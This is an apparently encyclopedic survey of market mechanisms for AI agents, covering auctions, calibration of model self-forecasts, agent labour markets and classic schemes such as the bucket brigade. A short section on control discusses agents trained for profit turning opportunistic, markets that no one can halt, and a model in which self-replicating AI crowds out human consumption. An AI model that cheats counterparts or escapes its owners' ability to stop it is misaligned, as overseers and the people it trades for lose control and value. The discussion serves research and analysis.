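# Market mechanisms for coordinating AI agents: gains from trade and consequences for safety

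## What a market among AI agents is, and what it is meant to achieve

In a market among AI agents, AI systems bid, pay and bargain with one another to settle which of them does which work and gets which resources. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can take actions along the way, such as searching a database, editing a file or making a payment. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM). An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Most systems that combine several agents use an orchestrator instead of a market. An orchestrator is a central program or model that splits up a job and hands out the parts. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant design.

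Markets are of interest because trade can create value. Suppose a company's valuation of a bug fix, the most it could pay without ending up worse off, is $5, and an agent can fix the bug with $2 worth of computing. The trade adds $3, the valuation minus the seller's cost, which economists call the gains from trade, or surplus. The price only determines how the two sides divide the surplus. At $4, the company keeps $1 and the agent's owner keeps $2. If an agent that needs $3 worth of computing wins the job instead, the trade adds $2 out of a possible $3, so the market has an efficiency of 67%.

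Whether the right agent wins depends on the mechanism, meaning the rules that turn bids or messages into an allocation and payments. A sealed-bid auction is a mechanism, and so is haggling over a chat channel until a deadline. Mechanism design studies how to choose these rules so that self-interested participants produce a good overall result. Designers value mechanisms that are incentive compatible, under which each participant does best by reporting its true costs or valuations, because no rule can pick the lowest-cost agent without learning which one it is. The field's theorems assume that participants understand their own interests and act on them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines whether mechanisms with good theoretical properties keep them when language models make decisions for people.

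### A worked example

Two agents, A and B, each have $10 to spend on computing. For a dollar, A can do 10 lookups of facts or 5 short mathematical proofs, and B can do 4 lookups or 4 proofs. Although A is better at both jobs, the two agents can get more done in total if they specialize. If each splits its budget evenly between the jobs, together they complete 70 lookups and 45 proofs. If B does only proofs, while A spends $1 on proofs and $9 on lookups, they complete 90 lookups and the same 45 proofs.

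| | Lookups, even split | Proofs, even split | Lookups, specialised | Proofs, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 25 | 90 | 5 |
| Agent B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 45 | 90 | 45 |

The same $20 now buys 20 more lookups and just as many proofs. This is because A could do two lookups with the money it spends on a proof, while B could do only one. Economists say that B has a comparative advantage in proofs.

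For each agent to end up better off, the two have to trade. If B sells A 20 proofs at *p* lookups each, both have the same number of proofs as under the even split. B then holds 20*p* lookups instead of 20, a gain of 20(*p* − 1). A holds 90 − 20*p* instead of 50, a gain of 20(2 − *p*). Both gains are positive at any price between 1 and 2 lookups per proof, and they add up to 20. At a price of 1.5, each agent gains 10 lookups.

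A manager who knew the four productivity figures could have assigned the same division of labour without using prices. Comparative advantage therefore explains why specialising is beneficial, but not why a market should arrange it. The argument for a market must also address who knows the figures.

### Hayek's argument, and its passage into computer science

The classic argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has all the information needed to find the best use of resources, though if one did, finding it would be a matter of pure logic. Much of this information concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot have this knowledge, but it goes stale quickly, and statistics lose it because they lump together things that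 differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide how resources are used.

They also need to know how their choices affect everyone else's, and Hayek argues that they can learn this from prices. In his example, a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price of tin rises, so its users economise, and demand rises for substitutes, and then for substitutes of those substitutes. Hardly any of these people know what happened, and nobody has ordered them to change. Hayek claimed that such adjustments are imperfect but move in the right direction, even though each participant watches only a few numbers.

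Computer scientists experimented with contracts between machines before they made much use of prices. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) let networked computers share out tasks through announcements, bids and awards, and demonstrated the scheme on a simulated network of sensors tracking road traffic. The machines cooperated, and their bids listed their positions and sensors rather than prices. Miller and Drexler (1988) introduced prices in *Markets and Computation*. They proposed "agoric" systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs own memory and processor time and charge one another for services. The paper draws heavily on Hayek, and argues that a program adds value whenever its output sells for more than its inputs cost, a rule it can apply without knowing anything about the rest of the system. Miller and Drexler thought nobody had built such a system because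 in small systems the bookkeeping takes more effort than it is worth, and because programmers could still keep the whole design in their heads. Drexler later proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a design in which many narrow services replace one powerful agent. The economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?* traces that proposal back to the agoric papers.

### Do AI agents know anything their operator does not?

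Hayek's argument concerned knowledge held by people on the spot. A company that runs all the agents, however, can read their logs and test them on thousands of tasks, so prices may reveal little that it doesn't already know. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) raise this objection in *MarketBench* and give two replies. First, even when everyone knows how a model is built, nobody can fully predict which tasks it will solve or how much computing it will use. Second, an agent is a model bundled with tools, data and a working environment, which often belong to someone other than the end user.

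They also model the value of agents knowing whether they can do a task. A principal has a task and two agents, one strong and expensive, the other weaker and cheap. Each agent inspects the task and learns whether it can do it. The principal pays only for success, so an agent that expects to fail stays out, and the cheapest capable one gets the job. For example, suppose the task is worth $10, the strong agent costs $3 a try and can solve 80% of tasks, the cheap one costs $1 and can solve 50%, and their successes are independent. The market then nets an average of $7.30 per task, compared with $5.00 for always using the strong agent, $4.00 for always using the cheap one, and $5.00 for running both at once.

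Fradkin and Krishnan prove that the market never does worse than these three fixed rules. But an orchestrator could do better than the fixed rules by trying the cheap agent first, checking the result, and calling the strong agent only after a failure. With the same figures and free checking, this approach nets $6.50, which captures about two thirds of the market's advantage over the best fixed rule. The case for bidding therefore looks strongest where checking the work is slow or expensive.

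Hayek's argument also depends on agents knowing what they can do. Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 (both since superseded), to forecast their performance on 93 software repairs. Each model solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but the models' average stated confidence ranged from 61% to 93%. The median forecast of how much text they would have to process was about a fiftieth of the true amount. Bids based on such forecasts carry little of the knowledge that the argument requires.

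A more basic challenge is that AI may undo Hayek's premise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that machine learning turns local know-how into data that a headquarters can own and copy, and also gives headquarters the capacity to use that data. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both managers' assets together, and let α be the share of that effort's value that a manager could realise alone. Central ownership is sure to produce more surplus if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. With α at 0.2, this condition requires coordination to raise productivity by more than 60%. But when the managers hold knowledge that they cannot hand over, the surplus is larger if they own the assets.

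Goldfarb's reply to that chapter, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that knowledge can also move outwards from headquarters. A good deal of tacit knowledge about marketing or supply chains is held there, and a restaurant owner with a capable AI might no longer need the franchise. Neither Goldfarb nor Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are writing about AI agents that bid against each other. Applied to such agents, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's point seems most damaging to the case for a market inside one company, where the agents' knowledge is already in files the company owns. Between companies, secrecy and ownership keep knowledge dispersed however good the technology for copying it becomes.

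### What an orchestrator does better

Firms exist because markets are not always the cheaper way to coordinate work, as the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937. Miller and Drexler applied his argument to software. Trading adds the costs of finding a partner, negotiating, keeping accounts and establishing trust, whereas an orchestrator simply gives an instruction. For a lookup that costs ten cents, even a short negotiation between two language models could cost more than a better match would save. A hub also needs fewer connections. By Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's count, ten units need 90 links if they deal with each other directly, but only ten if they all go through a centre. The centre can also discipline a member by cutting it off from the whole network. Economists call this choice "make versus buy". As Hanson's post summarises it, work tends to stay inside an organisation when it must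 fit closely with core decisions, or when a workable contract is hard to write.

The orchestrator's other advantage is that there is one place to inspect. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising agents across 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budgets equal. Errors grew 17.2-fold on their way to the final output when agents worked in isolation and nobody checked the parts, but 4.4-fold when a central coordinator checked them. None of the five designs was a market (in the "decentralised" one, agents exchanged messages as peers), so the comparison measures the value of checking, which a market might also provide if buyers examine what they buy. On step-by-step planning tasks, every multi-agent design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, which is a reason for caution about both orchestrators and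 markets.

A central orchestrator, however, has the burden of planning the whole sequence and working out which component deserves credit for success. Gemp and colleagues report that their markets solved more tasks than centralised orchestrators did, in domains that included mathematical reasoning. We should probably expect a mixture of the two approaches, like the "islands of central direction in a sea of trade" that Miller and Drexler described.

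### Markets inside one system and markets between owners

An internal market runs inside one operator's system, usually on virtual money. Miller and Drexler describe a precursor, Ivan Sutherland's scheme for sharing a computer, in which users bid for blocks of time with tokens and more important users received more tokens. When the user also owns the machine, the currency "simply circulates", as Miller and Drexler put it, and the owner gains information about where resources are scarce rather than wealth. The operator can reset an agent's balance or abolish the market at any time.

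In a market between owners, agents trade for different principals, usually with real money or goods. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users on the same date. One gives way, and the other compensates it in a virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its own user cares about more. The two kinds of market differ in who owns the agents. The currency can be virtual in both, but here the trade moves something of value from one person to another.

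Who owns the agents in a market affects how honest they are likely to be. Thomas Malone, who built an early task-bidding system for office computers, argued that programs could avoid the opportunism that burdens human markets, because programmers can simply write programs that do not cheat. Miller and Drexler agreed only for software from a single author or team, since authors in an open system have motives to exploit one another. They added that software which evolves under selection for market success may become opportunistic whatever its author intended. This applies to today's agents even inside one company, if the company trains them on profit.

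A bidding scheme that works when one laboratory trains every bidder may fail when the bidders belong to different owners who hide information or tune their agents to win. There may also be nobody who can see the whole of a market between owners, let alone halt it. Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another a sandbox economy. The more events inside and outside it affect each other, the more permeable it is. Deliberately limiting its connection to the human economy would keep a crash from spreading. But no single actor controls permeability, and they expect a large and permeable agent economy to arise by accident unless current trends change.

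### Value, distribution and control

In AI safety, alignment is the degree to which an agent's aims match what its principal, or people generally, want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the difficulty of achieving alignment to that of writing a complete contract. A developer cannot specify every contingency in the reward that trains an agent, so the agent may become very good at optimising for the wrong thing. Controllability is the ability of people to inspect, correct and stop a system. A system can have either property without the other. An operator can switch off a badly aligned agent that it watches closely, but there may be no single way to switch off a thousand well-aligned agents trading for a thousand owners.

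Judging a market of AI agents therefore means asking whether it creates value, who receives that value, and whether people can still steer the result. A market that does well on one of these questions may do badly on the others. In the example of lookups and proofs, trade creates 20 extra lookups at any price between 1 and 2, but at a price of 1.1 agent A's side gets 18 of them. The traders' surplus also leaves out externalities, which are costs or benefits of a trade that fall on people outside it. If A's 90 lookups slow down someone else's website, the site's owner bears a cost, so the market can be fully efficient when only the traders' gains and losses are counted and still do net harm.

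Poor alignment can also distort prices. Hadfield and Koh note that when agents shop for people and sometimes misjudge what they want, prices still reflect people's wants as long as each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The mistakes don't average out if the agents share a bias, perhaps because they share a model. Hadfield and Koh also describe a bleaker model, by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If nobody can reliably tell ordinary machines from variants that multiply faster, the variants take over. The economy stays active, but it consists entirely of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

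## Auctions that assign single tasks to agents

The simplest market for AI agents allocates one task at a time. A customer describes a job, several agents offer to do it, and one of them gets the work. Current designs resemble Smith's contract net protocol, with prices added to the bids.

### The contract net

The protocol connects a manager, which has a task to give out, with a number of possible contractors. It has four steps:

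1. **Announcement.** The manager describes the task, states who is eligible, lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline.
2. **Bids.** Contractors that are able and willing to do the task reply with an offer.
3. **Award.** The manager compares the offers and gives the task to the contractor it prefers.
4. **Report.** The contractor does the work and sends back the result, or a message that it cannot finish.

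A contractor can also become a manager by splitting its task into parts and announcing them, which creates a smaller contract net.

Smith's machines all served the same goal, so a manager could trust their bids. Agents with different owners have reasons to mislead the manager. In the original protocol, a contractor faced no penalty for abandoning a task, so a selfish one could bid for everything and complete only the jobs that paid best. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed that contractors agree beforehand on a fee for backing out. A selfish contractor can also ask for more than the job costs it, and the payment rule determines how much it gains by doing so.

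### First-price and second-price rules

Suppose a customer values a task at $10, and agents A, B and C could do it at costs of $3, $4 and $7. The surplus is largest, at $7, when A does the work. The customer holds a reverse auction, in which sellers compete and the lowest asking price wins. No agent sees the others' asking prices.

Under the second-price rule, the agent with the lowest ask wins and receives the second-lowest ask. If every agent asks for exactly its cost, A wins and receives $4. A makes a profit of $1 and the customer keeps $6.

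No agent can do better than to ask for its true cost. A winning agent receives the lowest ask among its rivals, so its own ask determines only whether it wins. It wants to win when the lowest rival ask is above its cost and to lose when that ask is below its cost, and asking for its true cost achieves both. Asking for more than its cost changes the outcome only when the lowest rival ask falls between the two, and then the agent misses a profitable job. If A asks for $5, B gets the work and A forgoes $1. Asking for less than its cost also changes the outcome only when the lowest rival ask falls between the two, and then the agent wins a job that pays less than it costs. If B asks for $2.50, it wins, receives $3 and loses $1.

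This proof doesn't depend on what the rivals do or why, so an agent doesn't need to model its competitors. It assumes that the agent cares only about the current job, a condition that Gemp and colleagues point out when they move from single auctions to sequential ones. It also assumes that the agents bid independently. If B and C rig the bidding by agreeing to ask for $10 each, A receives $10 instead of $4. The winner also has to trust whoever runs the auction, since a dishonest customer could claim that someone had asked for $3.10 and pay A that instead of $4.

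Under the first-price rule, the lowest ask wins and the winner receives what it asked for. The payment doesn't depend on a losing ask that someone could fake, but an agent that asks for its cost makes no profit, so it must add a margin. A larger margin earns more if the agent wins but makes winning less likely. Suppose each agent knows its own cost, and knows only that each rival's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $10. With three agents, the best margin is a third of the gap between the agent's cost and $10, if the others choose theirs the same way. A therefore asks for $5.33, B for $6 and C for $8.

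| | Winner | Price | Winner's profit | Customer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, all ask for their cost | A | $4.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $7.00 |
| First-price, all use the same formula | A | $5.33 | $2.33 | $4.67 | $7.00 |
| First-price, A asks for $6.50 instead | B | $6.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |

The customer pays more under the first-price rule here only because of these particular costs. If everyone uses the formula, the customer pays the same under both rules on average, across all the costs the agents might have had. The more serious problem is in the last row of the table, where A thinks its rivals are weak and adds too large a margin, so the task goes to B and $1 of surplus is lost.

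In much of the literature, agents instead bid for the right to do the task, and the winner collects the customer's $10. Each agent's valuation is then the reward minus its cost, which is $7 for A, $6 for B and $3 for C. Under the second-price rule, A wins with a bid of $7, pays $6 and makes the same $1 profit as before. Bidding below one's valuation, which economists call bid shading, corresponds to adding a margin to one's cost in the first version.

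### The price of anarchy

Recent designs for agent markets have mostly used second-price auctions or their extension to several items, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each winner pays for the loss it causes the other bidders by taking part. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simpler first-price rule may be good enough. Some of the largest auction markets, including display advertising, already use it.

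Their measure is the price of anarchy. Welfare in a single-task auction is the bidders' profits plus the money the platform collects, which together equal the winner's valuation. In the last row of the table, welfare is $6 out of a possible $7, or 86%. The price of anarchy is the lowest value this share can take, on average over tasks, for any distribution of valuations and any equilibrium (a set of bidding strategies in which no bidder would gain by changing only its own strategy). If the price of anarchy is 100%, strategic bidding never lowers average welfare.

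In equilibrium, a first-price auction achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest possible value, as Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos showed in 2013. To see why, let *v* be the valuation of the agent that values the task most, and let *p* be the highest bid among its rivals. Instead of its usual bid, this agent could draw a bid *b* at random between 0 and (1 − 1/*e*)*v*, with probability density 1/(*v* − *b*). It wins if *b* exceeds *p*, and then earns *v* − *b*. The density multiplied by this profit is 1, so the expected gain is at least (1 − 1/*e*)*v* − *p*. In equilibrium the agent must already earn at least this much on average, or it would switch. The platform collects the winning bid, which is at least *p*, so the agent's profit and the platform's revenue together average at least (1 − 1/*e*)*v*. The agent doesn't need to know that it has the highest valuation, because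 the random bid is always below its own valuation and cannot lose money.

A possible loss of 37% would deter most platforms. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the bound improves when there is a competitive floor, meaning that at least two bidders usually value the task at no less than some fraction α of the average top valuation. If at least two bidders always do, the bound rises to (1 − 1/*e*) + α/*e*. With α at one half, the market keeps at least about 82% of the possible welfare, and with α at 6/7, the ratio of B's valuation to A's in the example, it keeps at least about 95%. The bound improves because two bidders above the floor push the winning bid up to it, so shading can destroy only the value above the floor.

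The guarantee weakens quickly if the competition is unreliable. If the competing models reach 90% of the average top valuation on only nine tasks out of ten, the bound falls back to 63% with two such models, 74% with four, and 84% with sixteen. A platform can also supply the competition itself by entering its own model, which always bids its announced valuation. This works like a reserve price, and the platform's model needs to be good only on average, not on every task.

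The bound on the price of anarchy improves to 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86.5%, when agents' valuations are independent, meaning that one agent's valuation carries no information about another's. Agents' valuations are clearly related, since an easy prompt is easy for most models, but much of the relation might disappear once every agent has read the prompt. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the guarantee approaches 86.5% as the valuations come closer to being independent given the prompt. In their data, the prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's valuation, and adding a rival's valuation explained only 5 percentage points more. This is encouraging but weaker than it looks, because they estimated each valuation by averaging over similar prompts, which builds in some of the result. They also note that such percentages do not establish how close the valuations are to independence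 in the sense the theorem requires.

They then simulated auctions with 110 of the 112 models in EmbedLLM, a dataset of scored answers to more than 30,000 prompts. A model's valuation was its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost that grew with the model's size. Each bidder had access to its own valuation for each prompt, but only to its rivals' typical valuations for that kind of prompt.

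| Way of assigning prompts | Share of possible welfare | Share on its worst group of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, unfavourable equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Router: best model for each of 20 groups of prompts | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model for everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Random choice | 54.2% | 8.3% |

Losses were modest even in small markets. When one strong general model faced three weak specialists, the winner bid 29% below its valuation on average, and the market lost 5.1% of the welfare. Replacing one specialist with a second strong model cut the loss to 0.8%.

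The simulations are good evidence that bid shading is a minor problem when strong models have close substitutes. They are much weaker evidence that auctions outperform routers, which are programs that choose a model for each prompt. The valuations came from the prompts and the models' past scores, so a central router could have calculated them too and assigned every prompt perfectly. The auction did better because the bidders had this information and the router did not. The results also describe bidders in equilibrium, and agents still learning to bid could do better or worse.

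### Agents that misjudge their own chances

Every result so far assumes that an agent knows what a task is worth to it. For an AI agent this depends on its chance of success, because it pays for computing whether or not the work succeeds. Fradkin and Krishnan built this into MarketBench, their test of whether models can take part in markets. Suppose an agent receives its bid *b* only if it succeeds, and pays a penalty if it fails. If *p* is its chance of success, its average profit is *p* × *b*, minus (1 − *p*) × the penalty, minus the cost of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The profit is zero when

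*b* = (token cost + penalty × (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

Say the tokens cost $2, the penalty for failure is $5 and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Its break-even bid is then ($2 + $1) / 0.8 = $3.75. If the agent estimates its chance of success at 95%, it calculates a break-even bid of ($2 + $0.25) / 0.95, or about $2.37, and undercuts an equally able rival that estimates its own chance correctly. If the agent wins and is paid its bid, it loses about $1.11 per task on average.

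The second-price rule reduces the harm from overconfidence but does not eliminate it. Against the accurate rival, the overconfident agent would receive $3.75 and break even. If the rival instead succeeds 90% of the time and bids its own break-even price of $2.78, the overconfident agent still wins, but it loses 78 cents per task and fails twice as often as the rival would have. Incentive compatibility ensures that agents report what they believe, which is of limited use if their beliefs are wrong. An auction also favours such mistakes because it selects the most optimistic agent.

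Fradkin and Krishnan also scored their six models' forecasts for the 93 software repairs, which came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults with automatic tests. For four of the six, assuming the model's average success rate every time would have given better predictions than the model's own forecasts. The forecasts from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were slightly better than that average.

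To test how such forecasts would affect an auction, Fradkin and Krishnan converted them into break-even bids, with a penalty of $2. Each simulated auction had one bidder and a hidden maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1. The bidder won if it bid less than the maximum and received the maximum as payment, so truthful bidding was again the best policy.

| Model | Stated confidence | Actual success | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with perfect foresight |
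|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |

Underconfidence cost agents the most in this simulation. An agent that puts its chances of success at 63% must ask for about $1.17 just to cover the penalty, which is more than the highest price on offer. GPT-5.2 therefore turned down almost all the work, although it would have succeeded as often as Gemini. Gemini earned the most because it bid aggressively, not because it judged its chances well. Each auction had only one bidder, so Gemini's overconfidence could not take work away from a better agent. The simulation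 therefore leaves out the main harm of overconfidence in a competitive market.

Newer models may predict their own success more accurately. Fradkin and Krishnan also tested a simple remedy in MarketBench by giving each model a short summary of its own record on the other tasks, including its success rate and how far its past confidence had been off. The average gap between confidence and success fell from about 11 percentage points to 6, but profits barely changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The summary showed how well each model performed in general but not which tasks it would fail, and an auction needs information about particular tasks.

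### Correcting the bids

Another remedy is to adjust the models' forecasts without changing the models. In *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026), a planner model splits a question into steps, and the candidate models state their confidence for each step from 0 to 1. A separate program then corrects these numbers. It learned from public benchmarks with known answers how often each level of stated confidence was justified on similar questions. Each step goes to the model with the highest score. The score is the corrected confidence, raised to a power that compresses differences near the top, minus a weighted penalty for price and slowness.

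The models receive no payment in Agora and have nothing to gain from a false report. Agora is therefore more a router that consults its models than a market, but this makes it possible to study how well models judge their own accuracy without the added problem of dishonest reports. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 22 percentage points to 2 for grok-4-1, and from 18 to 10 for Qwen3-VL, which also handles images.

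The effect on accuracy was large enough to determine whether the auction was worth using. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a single model, an auction based on the models' raw confidence, and an auction based on their corrected confidence.

| Test | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
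| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (figures in papers, strict scoring) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

On four of the five tests, an auction on raw confidence did worse than using one model throughout. Some of the gains from correction are smaller than they appear. AIME has 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is one problem. On MMLU-Pro, splitting the question into steps brought accuracy to 70.0% before any auction took place. Accuracy then rose to 71.9% when the correcting program received feedback on which answers were right, and to 70.7% without that feedback.

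The clearest success was on SPIQA, where Grok was better at finding the relevant figure and Qwen was better at reasoning about it. The auction sent 81% of the searches to Grok and about a third of the reasoning steps, mostly the harder ones, to Qwen. The benefit nearly vanished on SciCode, where the correcting program had learned from competitive programming, not scientific code.

### Labour markets in which agents hire one another

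In the auctions above, a customer or platform chooses the winner by a fixed rule. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) instead lets the agents run the whole contract net, including deciding what to pay. Its market had 25 agents, built from five inexpensive models with five different sets of skills. Every agent was both a customer and a contractor. It could not do the tasks its principal gave it, so it had to hire another agent, and it could earn money by working for others.

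Each contractor submitted a secret price and a written proposal. The customer agent chose a contractor based on price, approach and reputation, inspected the finished work, and then paid between half and all of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. The 234 tasks came from existing benchmarks, so the researchers could score quality objectively, but the customers did not see the scores before paying.

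Liu and colleagues compared this market with the same agents doing their own tasks. Surplus per completed task, the quality-adjusted value of the work minus all computing costs, was 1.58 times as high in the market. Surplus per dollar of computing was 1.55 times as high, and wealth was somewhat more equal. These are substantial gains from trade, but this comparison did not include central assignment. Skills were private and each suited certain kinds of task, so an orchestrator with a list of each agent's skills might have achieved much of the same gain.

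Trade also had a noticeable overhead, because each decision to bid, choose or pay used computing power regardless of the job's size. Contracts for single tasks were not viable, so the researchers had to bundle ten similar tasks into each contract. This quantifies the old objection that small jobs are not worth bargaining over, at least for tasks of this size.

Payment was the weakest part. The customer agents recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but for work in the lower middle range, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. They underpaid for 14% of the objectively adequate work. Agents with a record of paying well tended to end up richer, which suggests that reputation helped somewhat. Instructing agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce the friction.

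When a rule change let agents see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families collapsed, and neither quality nor wealth improved. This prevents some of the exchanges in which comparative advantage would matter. Another change had the market replace three agents every three rounds, six times the normal rate, and both the quality of work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. Replacing agents that quickly seems to have removed good ones along with bad ones.

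*Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Diagon's) adds subcontracting, so an agent that wins a task can split it up and buy the parts from other agents by reverse auction. Trivedi and colleagues list it among the designs that use VCG payments, which are meant to make honest bidding the best policy at each stage.

Haoyang Li, Songwei Li, Xiao Liu and colleagues, largely the same researchers, present an earlier design in the poster *Dispersed Knowledge, Decentralized Decisions*. A language model assigned to each job picks the winner by weighing each bidder's price against its reputation. The winner then decides, as a human firm would, whether to "make or buy" each part of the job. If it estimates that one part would cost it $3 and another agent offers to do it for $2, it subcontracts that part and keeps the difference. An agent that solves a task can also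 publish its method as a patent and sell licences to agents that win similar tasks later.

In simulation, this market completed a larger share of jobs than a central planner did, and patents lowered its total costs. Agents whose skills suited the available work became richer than the rest. Because the jobs were also simulated, these results do not show how well language models judge what to make and what to buy. MarketBench's findings about cost forecasts suggest that models would find this hard, because a contractor that subcontracts has to forecast the cost of every part.

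### Where a central router does as well

Fradkin and Krishnan ran one of the few direct comparisons between a market and a router with the same agents. Their six models bid for 50 of the software repairs, and a failed task went to a different model for a second attempt. The market solved 29, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone with the same number of attempts. To test whether the bidding explained the difference, they replaced it with a router that used a single call to GPT-5.2-pro to read the task descriptions and assign a model to each task. The router solved 27 tasks. The market, run again under the same conditions, solved only 23, largely because Gemini bid overconfidently and won tasks that other models would have done better.

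The same market solved 29 tasks once and 23 another time, so a difference of four tasks is weak evidence of which method is better. The experiment does suggest that the advantage over GPT-5.2 came mostly from having several different models, which a router can use as well as a market can. When the bidders also received a summary of their past overconfidence, the market solved 28. These differences were all small compared with the effect of better tools. GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the same tasks when it could run tests and revise its work.

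Agora's results are similar. Zhou and colleagues compared it with several routers and with cascades, which try a cheap model first and call a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful. Agora did better on MMLU-Pro, scoring 71.9% against 69.3% for the best router. On SciCode, a cascade scored slightly higher than Agora, with 45.4% against 44.4%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no point in holding an auction if one model is better at everything.

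Some evidence favors markets. *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a blog post by one of MarketBench's authors, describes an experiment in which having a frontier model manage other models cost four times as much as letting them compete, and produced worse results. The two experiments do not necessarily conflict, because such a manager may use far more computing than the single routing call in MarketBench. A companion post, *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, suggests that routing is harder when a task depends on a lot of context. A router can probably handle a self-contained question, but to choose a model for the next step of a conversation that began three weeks ago and has since branched several times, it would first have to process all that context.

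Fradkin and Krishnan expect a mixture of the two methods, modelled on the scoring auctions that governments and companies use in procurement, where a bidder can win on quality as well as price. Agents would bid prices, and the platform would weigh each bid by the agent's record, such as the accuracy of its past forecasts and how often its work passed independent checks. They also doubt that a bid should be a single price. When they gave GPT-5.2 better tools and twice as much time, it solved 35 of the 50 tasks instead of 24, but used over 70 times as many tokens. An agent could instead list its chance of success at each level of spending and let the customer choose. Agents would then have to forecast several probabilities for each task, which would be difficult because their single forecasts are not yet reliable.

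## Chains of agents that buy and sell unfinished work

Many jobs take several steps, and the customer pays only for the finished result. A research report might need one agent to search for sources, a second to write a draft and a third to check it. Someone must then decide how much of the payment the searcher deserves, even though the result came two steps after its work. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In a market, agents can solve it by buying the unfinished work from the agent before them, improving it and reselling it. The searcher then earns whatever the drafter will pay for its notes.

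### The bucket brigade

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, described a scheme of this kind for programs made up of many simple rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, and the rules communicate by posting messages. When a situation satisfies the conditions of several rules, they bid for the right to act, and the highest bidders win. A rule's bid depends on its strength, a number that works like a bank balance:

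bid = *c* × specificity × strength

Here *c* is a small constant, such as 1/8, and specificity measures how detailed the rule's condition is. The winner's strength falls by its bid, which is added to the strength of the rules whose messages triggered it. When a reward arrives from the environment, all the rules active at that moment share it.

Holland compared each rule to a middleman. A rule stays strong only if later rules pay it at least as much, on average, as it pays earlier ones, and the later rules can afford this only if the chain eventually leads to a reward. No rule needs a record of the whole sequence, because every payment passes between neighbours. The payments also drive out rules that collect money without doing any work. Suppose a rule posts the message "draft ready" without writing a draft. The next rule needs both the message and an actual draft, so it usually doesn't act,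 and the first rule loses the bid it paid.

The scheme learns slowly. A reward first strengthens only the last rule in the chain. That rule can then bid more the next time, which strengthens the rule before it. A rule that acts *n* steps before the reward is therefore strengthened only after about *n* repetitions. Holland suggested speeding this up with a general rule that stays active throughout a task, such as "going home". The general rule grows stronger when the reward arrives, and the next time it passes part of the gain directly to the rule that started the task.

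### The Hayek machine

In practice, Holland's programs rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) blamed the sharing of rewards, which let a rule profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action made things worse. Eric Baum's alternative, the Hayek machine, auctions the entire problem to one agent at a time. Baum writes in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that the machine's prices come to estimate the future reward from using each agent. The prices also determine which agent acts next, namely the one with the highest estimate, and whether new agents can enter, which they can only if they do better than their direct competitors.

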